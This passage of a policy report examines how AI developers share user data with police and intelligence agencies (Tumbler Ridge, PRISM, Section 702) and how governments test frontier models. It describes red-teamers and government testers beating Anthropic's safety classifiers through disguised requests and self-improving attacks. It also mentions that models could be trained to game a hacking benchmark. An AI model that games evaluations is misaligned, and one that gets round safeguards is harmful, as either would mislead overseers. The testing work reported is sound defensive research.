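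Outsiders could check these two campaigns far better than the hacking, because propaganda has to appear in public to work. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters found some. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists in the Middle East Monitor, a British site, which said it was reviewing how it handles submissions. Langmoen's report for the broadcaster RFE/RL, *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, examined one of the invented writers. The reporters could confirm that the articles had been published under the names of people who did not exist, but only OpenAI and whoever received its evidence could trace those invented writers to ChatGPT accounts in Iran.

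In all three disclosures the suspects were foreign, and some of them probably worked for hostile states. Few people would object to a company reporting such suspects, but it is much harder to decide whether to report a troubled teenager who has only written about violence.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. DW reported that the victims were the killer's mother and stepbrother, at home, and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. The killer then committed suicide.

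OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days, which triggered automated alerts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Israel National News. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

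OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Republic. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The company also worried that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a commentary by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI.

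OpenAI did not know that the police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns. The police had not seen the conversations. Each side's information was ambiguous by itself, but combined it showed a person with a history of crises who had lived in a house with guns and was writing about shootings. A referral might still not have prevented the attack, since it was eight months away and the police could have visited again and found nothing illegal. But the referral would have given them a reason to ask whether there were guns in the house again.

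OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's federal police, only after the attack, as the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported. When the killer's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and reported that to the police too. Banning the first account had not kept the user off ChatGPT or brought in anyone who could help.

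### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. The Logic reported that they warned the company to change quickly or they would legislate, using planned bills on privacy and online harms. OpenAI's letter followed two days later.

O'Leary said that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, if there might still be a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new rules. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed but got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened the rules before February, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned and found this one.

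The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. On 4 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to several requests from Evan Solomon, the AI minister, including a contact point at the RCMP and a review of earlier flagged cases under the new standard, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson would not specifically confirm the review.

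Solomon also planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, Barrie 360 reported. Altman later apologised to the town, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI made these commitments to a minister under political pressure, and it can drop them more easily than a legal duty. They also apply only to OpenAI, so a user it bans can open an account with a developer that has made no such promise.

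### When a company may volunteer user data

The main American law on the subject is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing their contents. But a company may give messages to an American government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may also disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which probably covers some reports about hackers who abuse its service. A company may share account records, such as names and payment details, with other companies without an exception, but it needs one to volunteer them to an American government body.

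These exceptions permit reporting but do not require it. Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but has no similar general rule for threats of violence.

If no exception applies, American investigators need legal process. A subpoena, which a prosecutor can often obtain without a judge, gets basic details such as the customer's name, payment method and connection times. A court order gets more detailed records. Investigators normally need a warrant to get the conversations, and they can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days while they apply. Intelligence agencies can also use other powers to compel disclosure in secret, as the NSA did with its PRISM programme.

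OpenAI's old threshold closely resembled the emergency exception and may have been based on it. Reports under the new criteria fit the exception less clearly, because a user who has named no target or date less obviously poses an emergency. The good-faith test leaves some room for judgement, and a company that honestly feared a shooting would have a strong defence.

It is also uncertain how far the 1986 law covers chatbots, because Congress had messages between people in mind. A chatbot's developer could argue that it is the recipient of what users type, and the law lets recipients disclose messages sent to them. If a court agreed, the company's own privacy promises would become a more important limit on what it discloses.

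The act's definition of a governmental entity includes only American ones, which could have affected the Tumbler Ridge case. Read literally, the emergency exception would not let OpenAI send conversations directly to the RCMP, although OpenAI could give them to the FBI to pass on. The act does not stop a company from giving foreign police a customer's name, so a "direct point of contact" in Canada may work best for a quick warning, with the conversations sent later by another route.

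Canada's private-sector privacy law is more permissive. A company may tell a government institution about a customer on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime someone has committed or is about to commit. It may also disclose information in an emergency that threatens anyone's life, health or security, but must then promptly inform the customer in writing. Canadian privacy law therefore allowed OpenAI to call the police in June 2025 if it thought the danger serious enough, but did not require it to do so.

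British data protection law also lets companies volunteer information to prevent crime or protect life, if the disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has let British authorities send orders directly to American companies in serious cases. Canada began negotiating a similar agreement that year. Such orders help police who already have a suspect, but the RCMP did not have one in June 2025.

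### Why most flagged users are harmless

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. If its software flags 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 95 dangerous users and about 10,000 others.

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false flags

Only 95 of roughly 10,095 flagged users are dangerous, or about one in 106. The proportion is this low because, as in staff vetting, very few people are dangerous. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. At the same rates, a service with 500 million users would wrongly flag about 500,000 people.

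A company can reduce the number by having people review the flags, but stricter reviewers also dismiss more of the dangerous users. The table compares three rules using illustrative rates. Under the middle rule, reviewers refer 80 per cent of the dangerous users whom the software flags and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Under the strictest rule, they refer 20 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

| Rule for telling the police | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Dangerous users missed |
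|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every flag | 95 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Refer if a reviewer thinks violence is plausible | 76 | 100 | 24 |
| Refer only if the user gives a target, means and time | 19 | 1 | 81 |

The first rule would be unworkable. Police would spend nearly all their time on novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. Some visits would go badly, especially if armed officers met someone in a mental health crisis. People might also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, and then neither the software nor anyone else could guide them to help.

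OpenAI's threshold in 2025 was closer to the third rule. That rule protects privacy well, but it depends on dangerous people explaining their plans to a chatbot, and many won't. The middle rule seems best if reviewers can come close to the assumed rates. That is doubtful, because reviewers read the same words as the software and usually know nothing else about the user.

Police have other information about users, so the effects of a referral depend heavily on how they handle it. Suppose they had previously removed guns from the homes of 20 per cent of the dangerous users and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. If they checked their records on the 176 people referred under the middle rule, they would find such a history for about 15 of the 76 dangerous users and probably for none of the 100 harmless ones. Officers could visit those 15 first instead of visiting everyone. A company can justify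 a lower threshold if a referral leads to a records check than if it sends armed officers to a house. However, police would still receive private conversations from 100 harmless users, so the law should limit how long they may keep those conversations.

The Tumbler Ridge case alone can't establish when companies should report users to the police. The public knows about the one account that belonged to a killer, but not how many similar accounts OpenAI closed that month or how many of their owners hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues for openness over more reporting to the police. Companies could do both, and could start by publishing how many users they flag, review and refer in each country. The review that Solomon says Altman promised would be more useful if OpenAI published how many old cases met the new standard. Police would have to supply data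 on what they found after each referral, because companies rarely learn this themselves.

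## PRISM and the precedent of secret access to user data

OpenAI could decide whether to tell the Canadian police about a user, but American intelligence agencies can order a company to hand over messages and forbid it to reveal the order. The best-known example is PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting foreigners' communications from American internet companies. It became public on 6 June 2013, when *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. AI developers now hold similar private messages, and the law behind PRISM probably applies to these companies too.

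### What the documents showed

One NSA slide described collection "directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Paltalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple, as Elmer-DeWitt (2013) reported in *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency*. Microsoft joined PRISM first, in 2007, and Apple last, in 2012. According to *The Guardian*'s first report, which appears in Common Dreams' *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others* (2013), officials could collect material including search histories, emails, file transfers and live chats.

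Apple replied that it had never heard of PRISM and gave no agency direct access to its servers. The director of national intelligence then said on 8 June that PRISM was the government's own internal computer system, and that companies knew about the collection because they received written orders. Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013) reproduces the statement.

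These accounts are easier to reconcile than they first seemed. An order need not mention a code name, so Apple's staff may never have heard of PRISM. The phrase "directly from the servers" probably distinguished data that companies supplied from data that the NSA took from internet cables. Google said it sent the material by secure FTP, an ordinary way to transfer files, according to Techdirt's *Google Opens Up Some More* (2013). KALW (2013) relayed a *New York Times* report that Google and Facebook had discussed building separate secure portals for the government. Still, the companies' denials were narrower than their customers' main concern, which was whether the NSA could get their emails.

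The official account also covered only collection under one law. In October 2013 another Snowden document showed that the NSA and GCHQ had used a site in Britain to tap the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. The companies had not agreed to this and apparently did not know about it.

### How the orders work

PRISM operated under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. The clearest public description is a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent American watchdog. The process has five steps.

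1. Certification. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence set out what kinds of foreign intelligence they want. A secret court reviews their rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data, and can approve the surveillance for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
2. Directive. The two officials send a company a written order to help. The company can challenge it in the secret court.
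3. Targeting. The NSA chooses a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful information, and a "selector" that the person uses, such as an email address. A name or keyword does not qualify.
4. Collection. The FBI gives the selector to the company on the NSA's behalf. The company hands over everything sent to or from that address until the government tells it to stop.
5. Sharing. The NSA receives all of it, and the CIA and FBI may get raw copies.

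The same steps would work for a chatbot account. If the NSA had known which account the Iranian user was using to compile handbooks on American ships, it could have collected the conversations without waiting for Anthropic to notice them.

The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013. The number is now nearly 350,000 a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The government also collects the messages of Americans who write to those targets. This would happen less often with chatbots, because there is no second person in the conversation, but users do paste in other people's emails.

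### What the exposure cost the companies

Nobody has measured the total damage that the PRISM disclosures did to American technology companies. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud companies would lose about $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, based on a guess about how many foreign customers would leave. The legal damage is easier to document. In 2015 and again in 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement for sending Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data there.

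The companies responded by encrypting the links between their data centres. This protects against a tap on the cable but not against a directive, because the company can still decrypt the messages. Apple and WhatsApp went further with end-to-end encryption, which keeps the company from reading the messages. AI developers can't easily copy that, because a model needs the unencrypted text of a question to answer it. They could run models inside sealed hardware that hides the data from their own staff, but they would then lose the logs they use to catch hackers and propagandists.

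Companies also wanted to publish how many orders they received. On 14 June 2013 the government allowed this only if they counted the orders together with every ordinary police request. Google called this a step back for users, as Bracy reported in *Feds Permit Some National Security Data Requests; Obama Defends Programs*. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn went to the secret court, and in January 2014 they settled for the right to publish broad ranges. Almost every company then reported fewer than 1,000 requests per half-year, so readers learned very little from the counts, according to Hsu in *Internet Giants Disclose FISA Surveillance Requests For Customer Data*.

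Yahoo had fought an order years earlier, under the law that preceded Section 702. It lost in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and it could not tell its customers about the case until after Snowden's leaks. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a company had resisted or volunteered.

### Whether the law reaches AI developers

Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers". The definition has long included companies that store or process data for the public over a network, which describes companies that run chatbots fairly well. Anthropic acknowledges that the government can use FISA to request the content of conversations.

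In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The government wanted the change because the secret court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old wording. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for companies of that type, but Congress did not put the promise in the statute.

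The change probably made little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which the old definition already seemed to cover. It matters more for the data centres that house their computers, because an agency could now send an order to the data centre's operator and the developer might never learn of it. A developer can protect itself by encrypting what it stores and keeping the keys. The wider wording also weakens a developer's possible defence that a chatbot carries no messages between people. No public ruling settles either point.

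Some of the collection is too secret to assess. In *FISA*, Grayer (2026) notes that PCLOB's 2023 report mentioned a "highly sensitive technique" authorised only in 2022.

### After the law expired

Congress was supposed to renew Section 702 by 20 April 2026. It passed two short extensions while members argued over whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. The House voted 235–191 to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. AI makes the warrant question more pressing because a model can read far more messages than analysts can. Anthropic has refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

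Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that the secret court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. The orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits, and the court can still hold those that refuse in contempt.

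Some phone carriers had warned that they might stop helping if the law lapsed (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). That does not seem to have happened widely. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a renewal soon so that companies would not start refusing (summarised in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*). A developer that first received a directive after June might have a better case for refusing than Yahoo had, although the government would reply that the March approval still covers it.

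If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be slower and would exclude foreigners who merely know something useful. Senator Mark Warner wants to attach a renewal to a larger bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes including a renewal in a must-pass bill (Guariglia, 2026, *EFF to Congress*). A rival Senate bill would require warrants and narrow the definition of a provider.

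### Secret notices in Britain and Australia

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a "technical capability notice" if a senior judge approves. The notice requires the company to build or keep the means to obey later warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company applied, but it does not itself require the company to hand over data. The company may not reveal that the notice exists. The act defines communications to include signals between a person and a thing, so it applies more clearly to chatbots than the American law does.

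Apple reportedly received such a notice, aimed at encrypted backups, in January 2025. It could not confirm this, but the next month it stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. It also brought a legal challenge, and a tribunal refused the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new notice limited to British users. American political pressure seems to have helped Apple's customers outside Britain more than British law did.

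Australia's equivalent, passed in 2018, covers any electronic service with users in the country. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or, with two ministers' approval, order it to build a new one. They may not demand a "systemic weakness" that would endanger other users. Revealing a request or order without permission can bring five years in prison. Police have mostly asked for voluntary help, but a company may agree more readily when it knows an order could follow.

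### What AI developers report

In the second half of 2024, governments sent OpenAI 57 requests for account details, 13 for content such as conversations, and one emergency request. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620, 146 and 28 for the first half of 2026. Requests for account details and for content each grew about elevenfold in 18 months, though some of the increase must come from growth in users.

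OpenAI does not always comply with government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content but only one of ten emergency requests, according to its *Government Requests for User Data*. These figures cover only government requests, not users OpenAI reported on its own initiative. OpenAI must also report child sexual exploitation by law, and it sent 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house for this material in the first half of 2026.

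National-security orders do not appear in those totals, because the government requires companies to report them separately and in ranges. Anthropic publishes its figures once a year, after a one-year delay. This seems to match an option in American law that lets companies that wait a year report in narrower ranges, in steps of 100. Companies that report every six months must wait 540 days before including the first order about a new kind of product. A customer therefore can't use these reports to learn whether an intelligence agency has recently begun collecting data from a chatbot.

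### Whether allies can spy on each other's citizens

Critics have long alleged that Five Eyes agencies get around their own countries' laws by having partners do the spying and share the results. For example, the NSA could treat a British ChatGPT user as a foreigner abroad and a possible Section 702 target, while GCHQ would need a warrant to intercept the same conversations. If the NSA shared those conversations, GCHQ would have them without serving an order on anyone.

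GCHQ had access to PRISM material by 2010 and wrote 197 reports from it in 2012. It denied evading the law. Parliament's intelligence committee agreed in July 2013, after finding that a British warrant was in place for every report it examined that drew on information GCHQ had requested. But in 2015 a tribunal ruled that the sharing had breached human-rights law until December 2014, because the government had kept the safeguards secret. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the rules for receiving foreign intelligence.

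The critics' best evidence comes from Canada, where Justice Richard Mosley found in 2013 that CSIS had obtained warrants to monitor Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask Five Eyes partners to do some of the intercepting. He became suspicious after reading a public report by the watchdog for Canada's signals-intelligence agency. CSIS had used its allies in a way that no judge had approved, but it did have warrants, so this was not the wholesale evasion that critics describe.

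British law now forbids officials from asking a foreign government, without a warrant, to intercept the communications of someone in Britain, and an American presidential order bars agencies from asking others to do what it forbids. The rules are looser for material that a partner offers unasked. Chatbot conversations are more likely to be shared this way, because the NSA can get them from American developers without any request from London.

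Watchdogs from the five countries formed the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council in 2016.

| Country | Members of the council | What they can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | Programmes under the director of national intelligence |
| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office | Warrants, notices and agencies' records of how they used them |
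| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency; Intelligence Commissioner | The agency can see almost anything except cabinet secrets; the commissioner reviews certain authorisations |
| Australia | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Agencies' files and premises, with power to compel testimony |
| New Zealand | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Agencies' files and premises, with power to compel testimony |

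The council's members compare methods and discuss common problems, but the council cannot inspect agencies, and each member has legal powers only over its own country's agencies. If the NSA gave GCHQ a British user's conversations, the British commissioner could examine what GCHQ received and how it used the material, but not why the NSA had chosen that user. Agencies also usually require recipients to get permission before passing on shared secrets, which makes a joint investigation even harder.

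PCLOB, which did more than any other body to explain PRISM, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Donald Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI offered to help oversight bodies develop the expertise to examine how governments use AI for national security. Watchdogs need that expertise, but OpenAI has an interest in how they use it, because the company sells AI to governments and can receive secret orders from them.

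## Classified knowledge in AI safeguards: the nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, had helped it build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The NNSA did not hand over its secrets. Anthropic did not have to show the agency any customer's conversations, whereas under PRISM companies passed private messages to intelligence agencies.

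### Why neither side could do it alone

A developer needs someone who knows nuclear weapons secrets to check whether its model's answers reveal them. Most of the developer's engineers have no clearance, so they can't distinguish a classified detail from a textbook one or from an error the model states confidently. An official with a clearance can, but isn't able to give the company a list of forbidden facts because it would greatly help anyone trying to build a bomb.

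Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment anyone produces it, a rule nicknamed "born secret". Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a student who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A model trained on a great deal of public physics might produce a similar design, and a developer testing for this on its own could end up with classified documents on its servers.

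### How they built it

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, where it would not matter if the model wrote something classified. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

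After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could use, much as an agency writes a tearline. The list is not public, but it presumably describes what a worrying conversation looks like without giving the correct answers.

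Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier and then needed examples to test it on. Using real ones was difficult because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked each label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

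### How well it worked

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, Anthropic reported. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Those figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

So of the 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. Eighty is a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless nuclear questions would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20. As with threats of violence, even a much lower false-alarm rate would mean most flagged users were innocent.

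The scores may also overstate the classifier's performance, because Anthropic used the NNSA's feedback on the artificial prompts to improve the classifier and did not mention reserving unseen prompts for the final test, though it called the results preliminary.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. It soon produced false alarms during a crisis in the Middle East, when it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises many flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some worrying prompts, but the ones Anthropic described came from its own red-teamers. They did not know the classifier was running, which made this a good blind test. It does not show that the classifier has ever caught a real offender, and Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

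### Whether there was anything to protect

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model has only the knowledge in its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, it has none for the classifier to protect.

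Phillips's case is a fair answer to part of this, since he got close enough to a secret using public sources to worry the government. A classifier can also alert a company to a user's intentions, regardless of what the model can reveal. But Khlaaf's doubt about how much the filter prevents is reasonable. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes, from workshops with nuclear experts, that the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the nuclear material, not the knowledge. The NNSA's red-teamers know how much Claude could reveal, but the public can't resolve the disagreement while their findings stay classified.

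Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it, which a spokesperson told FedScoop would be easy. No other developer seems to have announced doing so. Five months later, the forum listed classifiers that flag keywords among several possible safeguards, and named no company that had adopted the NNSA's indicators. The forum had chosen to study the security of civilian nuclear sites partly because this did not require highly classified information, and it hopes to design tests that need none. Other developers may have adopted the classifier quietly, or they may have found that getting cleared staff and an agreement with the NNSA was harder than copying the software.

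The partnership was also vulnerable to political disputes. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but would struggle to update the indicators.

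### The agreements on testing before release

Nuclear weapons are a narrow subject with one obvious government expert, but for hacking, biology and chemistry, developers mostly deal with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024 and later renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so every major American laboratory was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

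CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from elsewhere in government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories when it launched in 2024.

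In Britain, AISI does similar work from inside the science ministry. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that AISI would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said that they had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A signals-intelligence agency may therefore also see a model that a developer shows to AISI.

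Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in the same month, the NSA and CAISI could use Mythos Preview but CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, could not.

### What testers get and what developers learn

Testers need more access than customers have. With only the finished product, they can't tell whether a model that refuses to design malware is incapable of it or was blocked by a filter. NIST says developers often supply testers with versions that have weaker safeguards or none.

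Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest description of this access. Testers from both institutes received several versions of Anthropic's models, from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it. They also got documents explaining how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores, which showed how close each attempt came to succeeding. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day.

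Anthropic learned that its classifiers were easier to fool than it had thought. Testers from the government institutes found several ways to disguise harmful requests and built software that improved its own attacks. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually, but one attack exposed a flaw so general that the company restructured its safeguards. The institutes tested several versions of those safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, so the episode is decent evidence that government testing can change what a company ships. The account comes from Anthropic, which chose what to disclose, but a developer has little reason to invent claims that outsiders repeatedly beat its defences.

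Microsoft also tests its own models, and its head of responsible AI said CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

### From public reports to a classified benchmark

CAISI published some of its findings until June 2026, including reports on the abilities and security flaws of DeepSeek's models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials had also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were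 contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

The order, which Trump had signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Trump had rejected an earlier version with a 90-day period, and his adviser David Sacks said that the shorter period would let laboratories comply without delaying anything, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Officials may or may not tell a developer how its model scored.

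The order left CAISI with a role but shifted power towards the intelligence agencies. The two sides were already competing for the work in May, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies had agreed, and he was talking about using the models as well as testing them.

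The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by 1 August and arranged to brief companies on the 4th. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A company that was not at the briefing would therefore have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its terms.

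### Findings that nobody outside can check

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote. The label might matter a great deal to a company if customers, insurers or foreign governments learned of it.

The agencies have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A published hacking test would show attackers which abilities the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. These risks justify hiding the questions, but not hiding the scheme's rules or the number of models tested, or keeping a developer from knowing that a result exists for its model. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open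 findings help other researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

Someone with a clearance, such as an inspector general or the staff of a congressional intelligence committee, could still independently check secret findings by comparing a sample of them with the evidence. For the nuclear classifier, the NNSA could also publish how many of its red-teamers' attempts produced classified information, without describing the attempts.

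### Testing by invitation

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order forbids turning the scheme into a licensing system. Earlier voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In 2023, companies made several to the White House, including one to have outsiders red-team their models. Wang and colleagues found that these companies scored an average of 53 per cent on what they had disclosed, and that the government had set up no way to monitor them. Companies' own safety policies are no firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, but a breach is hard to prove when a company has only promised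 to "consider" a pause.

The White House told developers that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards.

Testers depend on the companies they test. Anthropic's main lesson from its work with CAISI and AISI was that deeper access leads to better attacks, so a less willing company could get a more favorable result by limiting access. A developer might also delay access to its next model if an institute embarrassed it in public. CAISI is especially vulnerable because no statute guarantees its existence. It also has less staff and computing power than the companies, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold. She thought that the May agreements could help by bringing in more resources. However, help from the companies it tests is a doubtful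 basis for CAISI's independence. OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI, perhaps because it values the tests or perhaps only because it prefers CAISI to the NSA.

CAISI is not very independent of the White House, although its director, Chris Fall, describes its work as "independent, rigorous measurement science". The White House forced out Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because Burns had worked at Anthropic.

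A company may not feel free to refuse a government request. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their quarrel over military use. In June the administration made the company disable its newest models, citing what Anthropic called unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a test had anything to do with the order. But any developer that saw these events would think carefully before turning down a request described as voluntary.

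### Whether officials have held models back

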